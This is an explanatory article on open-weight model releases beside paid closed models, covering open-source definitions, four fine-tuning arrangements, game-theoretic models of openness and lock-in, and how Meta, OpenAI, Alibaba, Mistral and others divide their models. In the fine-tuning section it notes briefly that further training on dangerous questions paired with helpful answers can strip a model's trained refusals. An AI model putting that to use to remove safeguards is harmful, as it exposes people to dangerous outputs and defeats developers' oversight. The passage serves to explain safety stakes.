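# Open-weight releases alongside paid closed models, and customers who fine-tune the weights themselves

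## What does it mean to publish a model's weights and let customers fine-tune them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to follow the words it receives. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer adjusts repeatedly during training. Some AI companies keep the weights on their own machines and charge for access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Several publish the weights of one model, sell access to a stronger one, and earn money from customers who fine-tune weights, which means training them further for their own work.

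On 12 October 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, began offering what it calls its most capable models through a paid service for software developers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Customers use Muse Wonder by sending requests to it, but they can copy, keep and change Muse Spark Open.

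### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

Physically, publishing a model's weights means putting a very large file where other people can copy it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes weights as the parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. To run, a model also needs an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and inference code, which carries it out. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reported that the whole set fits on two linked Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. That works out at little more than one byte per weight.

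With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. Customers type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the model runs on someone else's computers. API use is usually priced per token (a word or part of one). Closed models vary in how much access outsiders get. Bengio and colleagues rank Google's Flamingo, which the public could not use at all, as the most closed, followed by Midjourney's image generator, which people can use only through its own interface, and then Anthropic's Claude 4, which other companies can build into their products. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API.

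An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Its licence may be generous or strict, and most developers keep the training data and training code private. Meta's Llama models, which came before Muse, are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta attached restrictive licence conditions and published the code for running the models but not for training them. Many people still call such models open source.

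Publishing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source under the best-known definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a separate definition for AI in 2024, which InfoQ (2024), a news site for programmers, summarised. Under this definition, anybody may use an open-source AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. They must also have the materials needed to modify it. Open-source software must come with its source code because that is the form in which a programmer would want to change it. OSI considers the equivalent for an AI model to be the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and running the training, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a competent engineer to build a roughly equal system.

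The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires developers to share training data only if they are free to pass it on, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. If others can look up or buy the data, developers must list it and explain how to get it. If nobody may lawfully share the data, as with patient records, developers must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Young's (2026) *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* therefore goes slightly too far in treating the training data as a key element of the definition.

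*AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, criticizes this compromise. It argues that training data are the source code of a neural network, because they program it, and that a definition that lets developers withhold any of them makes no sense. OSI answers that engineers who want to change a trained model do not normally go back to the original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the few fields where all the data are free to share. Fine-tuning supports OSI's first point, because a customer can alter a model a great deal without seeing the developer's training data. But Schneier's objection matters to anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, or whether it learned something it should not have.

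Neither side thinks that weights alone are enough. When volunteers tried the draft definition on real models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, for missing components or unsuitable licences; OSI cautions that these results certify nothing. The better-known releases have not moved closer since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of the data that OSI asks for. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this finding are OSI's older ones for software, so its scoring on the other points is not a test against the AI definition.)

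A developer that publishes a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. A customer who downloads one of the popular open-weight models should therefore expect very little documentation of how it was made.

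A company's position can also change from one model to the next. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by a firm of software industry analysts, counted 51% of the 96 models it tracked in September 2026 as open in some fashion, and found developers crossing the line in both directions:

- **Meta** published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, kept the first Muse Spark largely to its own products in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and returned to open weights with the small Muse Glimmer and then Muse Spark Open.
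- **OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, sells closed models and in August 2025 released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **Mistral**, a French developer, publishes the weights of some models, Mixtral among them, and sells others commercially.
- **Moonshot**, a Chinese start-up, released the weights of Kimi K2 and then put the much larger Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence.
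- **Alibaba**, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, put a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a standard open-source software licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive one.
- **Thinking Machines**, an American start-up, released Inkling, one of the few open-weight models from outside China that RedMonk ranks among the largest and best of 2026.

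### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. For example, a home insurer might receive thousands of letters a month about burst pipes and stolen bicycles. Its staff turn each letter into a short record of the claim type, the date of the damage, the policy clause that applies, and the next step. A general-purpose model can attempt this from written instructions, but it may confuse the insurer's categories or word the records differently from the staff.

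The insurer has an archive of old letters, each paired with the record an experienced clerk made of it. An engineer fine-tunes a model on these pairs. The training software runs a letter through the model, measures how far the output is from the clerk's record, and adjusts the weights to make output closer to that record more likely. It repeats this over the whole archive, often several times. The engineer doesn't have to write rules for particular kinds of claim, such as burst pipes. The result is a derivative, a version of the general model (the base model) that writes records the way the insurer's own clerks do. Some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which does the same job at lower cost.

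Unlike fine-tuning, written instructions don't change the weights, and the customer has to send them again with every request. OpenAI once compared a general model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to having it altered, as quoted by the software company Tessl in an article on OpenAI's retreat from the service. Fine-tuning need not be commercial. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages that the big developers neglect, along with legal drafting and medical note-taking.

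Fine-tuning on pairs of letters and records teaches a model to handle claims. The same method, used with pairs of dangerous questions and helpful answers, can teach it to drop the refusals that its developer trained into it. So it matters who can see the customer's training data and who can step in afterwards, and both depend on where the weights are.

### Four arrangements

If the insurer decides to fine-tune, it can do so in four ways, which differ more in who is in control than in the result.

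| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through a closed model's API | Vendor only | Customer and vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Managed fine-tuning of an open-weight model | Vendor normally holds the derivative; anyone can hold the base model | Customer and vendor | Vendor, while the derivative runs on its computers | Vendor can stop running the derivative; nobody can recall the base model |
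| Public download that the customer trains itself | Customer, and anyone else who downloads the base model | Customer only | Customer only | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |
| Weights under private contract, on the customer's own servers | Vendor and customer | Customer only | Customer; vendor only as far as the contract provides | Vendor by legal claim; customer by deleting its copy |

In the first arrangement, the insurer uploads its letters, the vendor trains the model on its own computers, and the insurer gets an address to which it can send new letters, but never the model file. The vendor can screen the letters before training, monitor what the derivative produces and switch it off. A customer can lose its derivative even if it has done nothing wrong. In May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start new training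 jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Derivatives that customers have already made will work only until OpenAI retires the base models beneath them, as OpenAI's *Deprecations* page confirms.

To the insurer, managed fine-tuning of an open-weight model looks much the same as managed fine-tuning of a closed one. It still uploads its letters to a vendor, which trains and runs the derivative and may have had no part in building the base model. But if the vendor closes the service or raises its price, the insurer can repeat the training elsewhere, because the base model is public. The insurer is safer still if the vendor lets it download the derivative, though the vendor can then no longer see how that copy is used.

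When the weights are public, the insurer can download them and do the training without a vendor. Mint lists Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places that offer the weights of Muse Spark Open. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model with PyTorch, the free software that much of the industry uses to train its models. No AI company receives the insurer's letters. If the insurer rents computers for the job, a cloud company owns the machines, but Meta still learns nothing about the letters or the derivative. However, CNA notes that running such models at scale can take a great deal of computing power and expertise. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published in September 2026, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge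 and 18% named difficulty in fine-tuning or customising.

Private delivery lets a vendor sell a model to customers who will not send their data out, without giving the model to everybody. The vendor copies the weights to the customer's servers under a contract that sets out what the customer may do with them. The model is not open-weight, since the public cannot download it, but after delivery the vendor sees no more of its use than if it were. The contract can require the customer to report on its use, admit auditors, or delete the weights when the licence ends. Unless the vendor has also built in a technical lock, it must rely on the customer to comply, or go to court. Every delivery also adds a place from which a thief could take the weights, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones, possibly with none of the precautions.

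In client-side fine-tuning, the customer holds the model's weights and controls both the data and the training run. The vendor either publishes the weights for download or delivers them privately. Either way, the vendor can no longer monitor the model or, in practice, take it back, and most of the safety and legal questions about client-side fine-tuning come from this loss of control. A company that runs a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues observe that the developer can't make anyone adopt it, and that deleting a model from a website deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies already on other people's machines.

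Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training because others would be able to modify it and run it independently, Mint reported. Meta cannot check whether that training survives a customer's changes, and if the modified model does harm, Meta will have no record of how the customer changed it. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled who should be responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified to cause harm.

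## Why would a company give away a model it paid to train?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up income and control. Any company with enough computers can run the model and sell access to it, often in direct competition with the developer. Developers accept this when they expect to gain more by selling another product, reaching customers they cannot serve themselves, winning over programmers, or hurting a rival that depends on selling models.

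Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. AI models need chips and data centres, so companies that sell those gain when good models are free. According to *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, a McGraw Hill teaching article for business students, cheaper models can enlarge the market for the chip maker Nvidia because more organisations can afford to run one. Microsoft has invested heavily in closed models, but it also rents out computers through its cloud business, and customers who fear depending on one model supplier may prefer a cloud that offers many. The article infers these motives from what each company sells, so they are plausible but not documented.

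Nvidia and Microsoft benefit no matter who trained the model, but a developer needs a complement of its own to justify paying for the training. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to fine-tune and run them on Alibaba Cloud, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Because Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, other cloud companies can run that model too, and Alibaba earns only from customers who prefer its service.

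Some developers have too few computers to meet demand. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot released the weights, which it had promised to publish by 27 July, and customers it had turned away could then use K3 through any hosting provider that ran it. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights makes use of computers that other companies have already bought.

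Moonshot earns nothing from a customer who uses another hosting provider unless that provider has agreed to share revenue. But it gains users and influence, and it can keep selling its own subscriptions and API access. Chan says American export controls on advanced chips, in force since 2022, make this trade-off more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain it. The order of events also doesn't prove that the shortage caused the release. Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K2, and it did not answer Krywko's request for comment.

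Programmers tend to build on the models they can get, writing tools for them, publishing improved versions and getting used to their quirks. If enough programmers choose the same family of models, its design becomes a standard, and its developer gets improvements and feedback that it did not pay for. McGraw Hill gives this as a reason for Meta to publish weights. Alibaba has had more success lately. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models, a figure quoted by Xu and colleagues. It measures what people upload, not what businesses use.

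Setting a standard also helps competitors. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, built one of its R1 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and kept the same architecture. A customer with software for fine-tuning the Alibaba model can use much of it on the DeepSeek model.

A free model also limits what rivals can charge for a comparable one. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a fall in the price of AI models hurt companies such as OpenAI more than it hurt Meta. This reason became weaker for Meta in April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, at first without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. A company that sells access to a closed model can also lose revenue when prices fall.

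Publishing weights also makes it easier for customers to leave, which gives a developer hoping to keep them reason to worry. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is costly to replace.

### A game between a developer, a customer and a rival

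Xu and colleagues modeled this tension as a mathematical game with three players, and revised it substantially in November 2026. The incumbent is a developer that already sells a model. The customer is an independent company that adapts a model into a product for its own users, as when a software firm builds a claims-handling tool for insurers. The entrant is a second developer that releases a competing model later.

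The game lasts two periods. In the first, the incumbent chooses a licence fee and a degree of openness. The fee, *w*, is a charge per unit of use for running the model on the incumbent's own service, and it can be high or low. Openness, *η*, is a single number for everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and generous licence terms. The customer then decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which users use more. For simplicity, the amount of use equals *Q*.

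If the customer earns *θ* from each unit of use, its profit in the first period is:

(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)

The first part is income after the fee. The second is the cost of adaptation, in which *c* measures how hard the work is. The cost rises with the square of effort, so each improvement costs more than the one before, and openness divides the whole cost. The customer does best to stop when the next improvement would cost more than it brings in, which happens at:

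Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c

So the customer adapts more when the model is more open and when the fee is lower.

In the second period the entrant arrives, and the customer either stays or switches. Both developers now make their models as open as they can, because the game ends there and they have no later rival to fear. Writing *M* for the maximum openness, the cost of adapting each model is:

Staying: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + M)]

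Switching: cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + M)]

The outcome depends on the difference between kQ₁ and η₁. The customer has spent a period learning how the incumbent's model behaves, where it fails and how to test it. That experience makes further work on the same model family cheaper, and *k* measures by how much. In the basic version of the game, the experience is worthless on the entrant's model. Xu and colleagues call the result learning-based lock-in. The incumbent charges no exit fee, but a customer that leaves must learn again.

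The entrant benefits from whatever the incumbent made public in the first period, such as model designs, training scripts and testing tools, because the customer can reuse it. This is why η₁ lowers the cost of switching.

The entrant always charges the low fee. Xu and colleagues restrict *k* to a range in which the incumbent must match that fee in the second period to have a chance of keeping the customer. With equal fees, the customer stays if kQ₁ is at least η₁, meaning that what it has learned privately is worth at least as much as what the incumbent has given to everyone.

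### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

More openness in the first period has two effects on the incumbent. It encourages the customer to use the model more, which brings in more fees and more learning. It also makes the entrant more attractive. Within the permitted range of *k*, openness adds to the entrant's advantage faster than it adds to the customer's learning, so for each fee there is a limit beyond which the customer leaves:

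η₁ ≤ k(θ − w₁) ÷ [2c − k(θ − w₁)]

Below that limit, openness only adds to the incumbent's profit. It therefore never pays to stop short of the limit if the incumbent means to keep the customer. If it means to let the customer go, it may as well be fully open and collect fees on as much use as possible. Only three plans are worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open, and lose the customer to the entrant in the second period.
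- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but restrict openness just enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee. The customer then uses the model more and learns more, so the incumbent can be more open than under Defend and still keep it.

The most profitable strategy depends on *k*. When learning has little value, the incumbent chooses Harvest, because it could keep the customer only by making its model very closed, and it would lose too much first-period income. As learning becomes more valuable, the customer's second-period fees become worth protecting, so the incumbent moves to Defend and openness drops sharply. Openness then rises again, because a customer with more to lose by leaving will stay even if the model is more open. Eventually the extra use from a low fee, and the resulting lock-in, are worth more than the high fee, so the incumbent switches to Dominate and openness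 jumps upwards.

The example below illustrates the pattern with parameters that Xu and colleagues chose for their diagrams: θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. None of the figures come from a real company. The profits are the incumbent's totals over both periods, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Best plan | First-period fee | First-period openness |
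|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 |

In the middle row, with a high fee and no openness, the customer's effort would be 1.25 and its learning would be worth 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Each unit of openness adds 0.25 to the value of that learning and 1 to the entrant's advantage. The two are equal at an openness of one third, so the incumbent stops there. The customer's effort is then 1.67 in the first period and 7.5 in the second. The incumbent earns 2.5 × 1.67 = 4.17 in the first period and 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 in the second, or 7.92 in total. Harvest would have brought in 7.81, all in the first period.

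As *k* rises, the incumbent leaves Harvest at about 0.192 and Defend at about 0.237, and the permitted range ends at about 0.267. Openness therefore starts at 1.5, falls to about 0.32, rises slowly to 0.42, jumps to 1.14 and then approaches 1.5 again. A developer with very loyal customers can thus appear as generous as one with no hope of keeping its customers.

### How a duty to be open can backfire

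In the game, full openness always sends the customer to the entrant. If a government requires it, the incumbent has no reason to offer a low fee to build up the customer's learning, so it chooses Harvest and charges the high fee. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if it leaves society worse off. They measure society's gain as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users, leaving out safety and the cost of complying with the law.

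At a *k* of 0.26, the mandate raises openness only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.5, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Its second-period effort rises a little, from 13.55 to 14.06, because the entrant's model is now cheaper to adapt. The total gain falls by 3%, from about 158.7 to 154.2.

The mandate serves most customers in this example better than that suggests. If *k* is 0.20, it overrides the incumbent's decision to restrict openness, and the total gain rises from about 56 to 154. At 0.25 the incumbent would have chosen Dominate, as at 0.26, but the mandate still raises the total from about 145 to 154. The trap appears only when *k* is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, a narrow band at the end of the permitted range.

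The trap also disappears easily. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let part of the customer's experience carry over to the entrant's model. This multiplies the divisor in the switching cost by a further term, (1 + k̂Q₁), where k̂ measures how much experience carries over. The incumbent then finds the customer harder to keep and must restrict openness more. With the same fees and costs as before, the trap vanishes once k̂ reaches about 0.005, and Dominate vanishes at about 0.018. The learning that stays with the incumbent's model has to reach about 0.257 for a trap to exist at all. An engineer who has built tests for one language model usually knows something useful about testing the next, so the trap seems to be a rare case in this example, though it could cover a wider range under other parameters.

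The trap also shrinks if published material is less useful to the entrant than the basic game assumes, and it disappears if the material is less than two thirds as useful as assumed. In a case with a slightly lower high fee, adding an ordinary running cost of 0.25 per unit of use turns the mandate's effect at a *k* of 0.26 from a loss into a gain. A small cost of entering the market widens the trap somewhat. A larger one gives the incumbent another motive for secrecy, because it can keep its model closed enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge the high fee in both periods. In the example, a mandate that prevents this leaves society better off, even after counting the entrant's cost of entry.

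A regulator that looks only at what a developer publishes will miss how the developer changes its fees. The effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the information, because technical documents given in confidence to an authority need not help a competitor the way published weights and tools do.

### When the law defines "open"

Real rules usually set a standard and penalise developers who miss it, which leaves them a choice that a full mandate would not. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but denies the exemption to models that the developer monetises. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a standard changes what developers release.

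Their game has a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model, but no rival developer. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. A regulator has already announced a threshold for counting as "open" and a penalty for falling short of it. The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open models are exempt.

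Openness costs the developer part of its share of the revenue, since it can no longer charge for every use, and it costs money to document and release a model safely. In return the developer gains reputation and saves on hosting, because the specialist now runs the model itself. Qiu and colleagues show that the developer will stay closed and accept the penalty if:

penalty < threshold × (revenue given up + cost of release − reputation gained − hosting saved)

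If the regulator adopts a stricter definition, it needs a larger penalty to make developers meet it. Otherwise the developer pays the penalty and releases nothing more. Its profits and the specialist's revenue fall, and the model is no more open than before. When both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

Below that point, the effect depends on how good the model is before anyone adapts it. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both sides. The specialist improves the model a great deal once it has access, so there is more revenue to share, and the prospect of a penalty gives the developer better terms, which makes opening the model worthwhile. If the model is strong, the developer could have earned good money without the specialist's help. Forcing the developer to open it moves profit to the specialist and improves the adapted model.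 Qiu and colleagues point to Meta, which gave up licensing income on Llama while outsiders adapted the model to make Vicuna and Alpaca.

Their game also offers a reason why unregulated developers tend to keep their strongest models closed. A developer gains less from outsiders' work when its model already sells well without it. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, treat the competing models as equally capable, and their incumbent has only one model to offer. Neither game therefore represents a company that publishes one model to help sell a better one.

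Qiu and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the Xu game for fixing the developer's level of openness. In the November 2026 version, the incumbent chooses its own. The two papers now differ mainly in how the developer can respond to a rule. In one it can raise its fee, and in the other it can stay closed and pay. A real developer could do either, so a law that forbids only one response encourages the other.

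### How far to trust these results

The licence fee matters most. In the Xu game, the customer always pays the incumbent to run the model, even when the incumbent is fully open. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who runs the downloaded weights itself doesn't buy that service, and they leave self-hosting and other hosting providers out of the game. Harvest, which combines full openness with a high fee, would be hard to sustain if another company could host the same weights for less. The game fits Alibaba's cloud customers reasonably well but fits client-side fine-tuning badly, because a customer who fine-tunes the weights itself may never pay the developer. Learning can still tie that customer to a model family, but the developer then needs some other way to profit from the customer's loyalty.

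The customer also chooses its effort to maximise profit in the current period, ignoring how today's work will lock it in later. A company that foresaw this might demand a discount, or keep its tests and data in a form that works with several models. Xu and colleagues list forward-looking customers as an open question.

Some evidence suggests that switching models is costly. Xu and colleagues cite research in which rewording instructions without changing their meaning altered how models ranked, so a prompt tuned for one model may suit another badly. They also cite work showing that adapters trained on one version of a model can perform worse after the developer updates it. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, respondents said that investment in prompts, guardrails and automated workflows makes it more expensive to change models. The survey was descriptive and can't be used to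 estimate the added expense.

Other evidence suggests that much of the work carries over. LlamaFactory, a free fine-tuning tool, supports more than 100 language models through shared code. According to McGraw Hill, businesses now use harnesses, software that connects a model to their tools and data and lets them switch models. If harnesses keep improving, k̂ will grow relative to *k*, and lock-in through learning will weaken.

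Modest evidence supports the claim that adapting a model takes enough money or effort to influence a customer's choice. In one project that Xu and colleagues describe, a two-hour fine-tuning run on a version of Llama cost about $3 in computing, but the researchers rated the engineering effort as high. A 2025 survey by McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation found that 60% of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, while 48% of respondents preferred closed tools because they deliver results sooner. The survey responses are impressions, and they don't separate the effect of open weights from other differences between the products.

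Nobody has measured *k*. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to do so but have not yet run it. They would randomly assign similar engineering teams to spend different amounts of time with one model, then give them new tasks, some on that model and some on a competitor's, and compare the cost of reaching the same quality. The saving on the familiar model would give *k*, and the saving on the competitor's would give k̂.

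## Which models are released and which are kept closed?

A company that publishes one model and sells another has to give customers a reason to pay. Most keep their strongest model closed, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). The model they publish may be smaller or older than the paid one, limited to text, or missing the software that makes the paid one convenient. Other developers publish their best model after offering it only to paying customers for a few weeks.

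### Meta's changes of course

Meta published the first Llama weights in February 2023. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over what other people built, while rivals made more money by selling access to closed models. Llama downloads reached 1.2 billion by early 2026, according to crypto.news. But NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* recounts that Llama 4 fell short of expectations in April 2025, and that Meta responded by spending billions of dollars on data centres and staff. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and built a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, around Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

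Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. Companies needed an invitation to use its API. Fortune reported that, in Meta's published benchmarks, the model competed with the leading closed models on many tasks but did not beat them on every task. Wang said Meta was developing bigger models and planned to open-source future versions.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that runs on a laptop. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. This method suits a company that keeps its large model closed and releases a small one. Once the large model exists, the small one costs little to train by comparison, and people who download it get only part of what the large one can do.

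Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it sold. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in a 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. A few weeks later, on 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it released two closed models, Muse Wonder and a premium version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta already had better models to sell when it published Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

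Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. PyTorch's announcement supports this, since it called the model Muse Spark 1.2. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimates that the safety training lowered its score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks.

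Wang's explanations have changed along with the products. In April he said the closed release was a first step and open versions would follow. He then told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier open-source approach no longer suited its most advanced models, and that it had kept Muse Spark closed because early training showed higher risks, including biological ones. Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models* summarises that interview. TechCentral.ie reports that in October he told Bloomberg that Meta does not usually open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

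Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta trained the model further and tested it against the release thresholds in its own safety framework, which fits Wang's safety reason. But Meta was also selling a successor by then, so a company thinking only of revenue could have chosen the same date. The two motives would lead to different decisions if Meta had a model that passed its safety tests and was still its best product. Meta has not published such a model since Llama.

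Meta also lost few sales by publishing Muse Spark Open. Lambert places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so anyone who wanted the strongest free model could already use a better one. Meta may still gain users from the release, because Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first.

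### How other companies divide their models

OpenAI's open-weight models differ from its paid closed ones in size, age and features. The two gpt-oss models have about 120 billion and 20 billion weights and handle only text. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that also accepts images. By October 2026, gpt-oss was more than a year old, and OpenAI's strongest model was GPT-6 Astra, which is also closed.

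Google separates its open models from its closed ones mainly by size. It has published the open Gemma models since February 2024, drawing on the research behind Gemini, its closed family. One version of Gemma 4, a recent release, has 31 billion weights. Google does not disclose the size of its Gemini models, but Lambert counts the newest, Gemini 4 Argon, among the strongest models anywhere.

Releasing a small model gives away less capability than the model's popularity might suggest. In September 2026 Mozilla compared the best open and closed models by the hardware needed to run them. The best model that fits on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single server scored 10 points below. Customers who fine-tune on modest equipment therefore face a much wider gap than headlines about the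 largest open models suggest.

Meta's own tests suggest that benchmark scores can understate the advantage of a larger model. Meta ran Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each run's score on the kinds of task Meta had trained for against its average score on other tasks. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta, which sells the stronger model, attributes this to the larger pretrained model it started from. If the finding holds for other companies' models, customers can use fine-tuning to catch up on tasks for which they have plenty of examples, but not on tasks they didn't foresee.

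In 2025 Alibaba sold its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, through its own services and published the weights of smaller ones. In 2026 it published the weights of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, with limits on commercial use. That model has 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill more than twice the memory of the two linked Apple computers that can hold Muse Spark Open, so most customers would still need a hosting provider. The 27-billion-weight version got more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news feed.

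Mistral has moved in the opposite direction to Meta. It kept the weights of its first Large model (February 2024) and Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) closed, but in October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which it calls its flagship. The model has a trillion weights, uses 52 billion of them at a time, and reads images as well as text. Mistral now says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly.

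### Selling access first and publishing the weights later

A developer that plans to publish its best model can still charge for it first. It announces the model, sells access through its own API, and promises to release the weights later. Until then, no other company can host the model, so nobody can undercut the developer's price. Customers who want the model immediately have to sign up with the developer, and some will stay out of habit once cheaper hosts appear.

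Several developers left a gap of this kind in the second half of 2026.

| Model | First announced or sold | Weights published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | Due by 27 July | Up to 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 18 August | Listed as 4 September | 17 days |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 5 October | 16 October | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 days |
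| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | On sale by 10 August | 15 October, as Muse Spark Open | At least 66 days |

The first two announcement dates come from Lambert, though Krywko dates Kimi K3's a day later. The evidence for GLM-5.3 is thin because it consists only of a difference between Lambert's date and the one in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open-weight models, and the catalogue may have recorded a different event.

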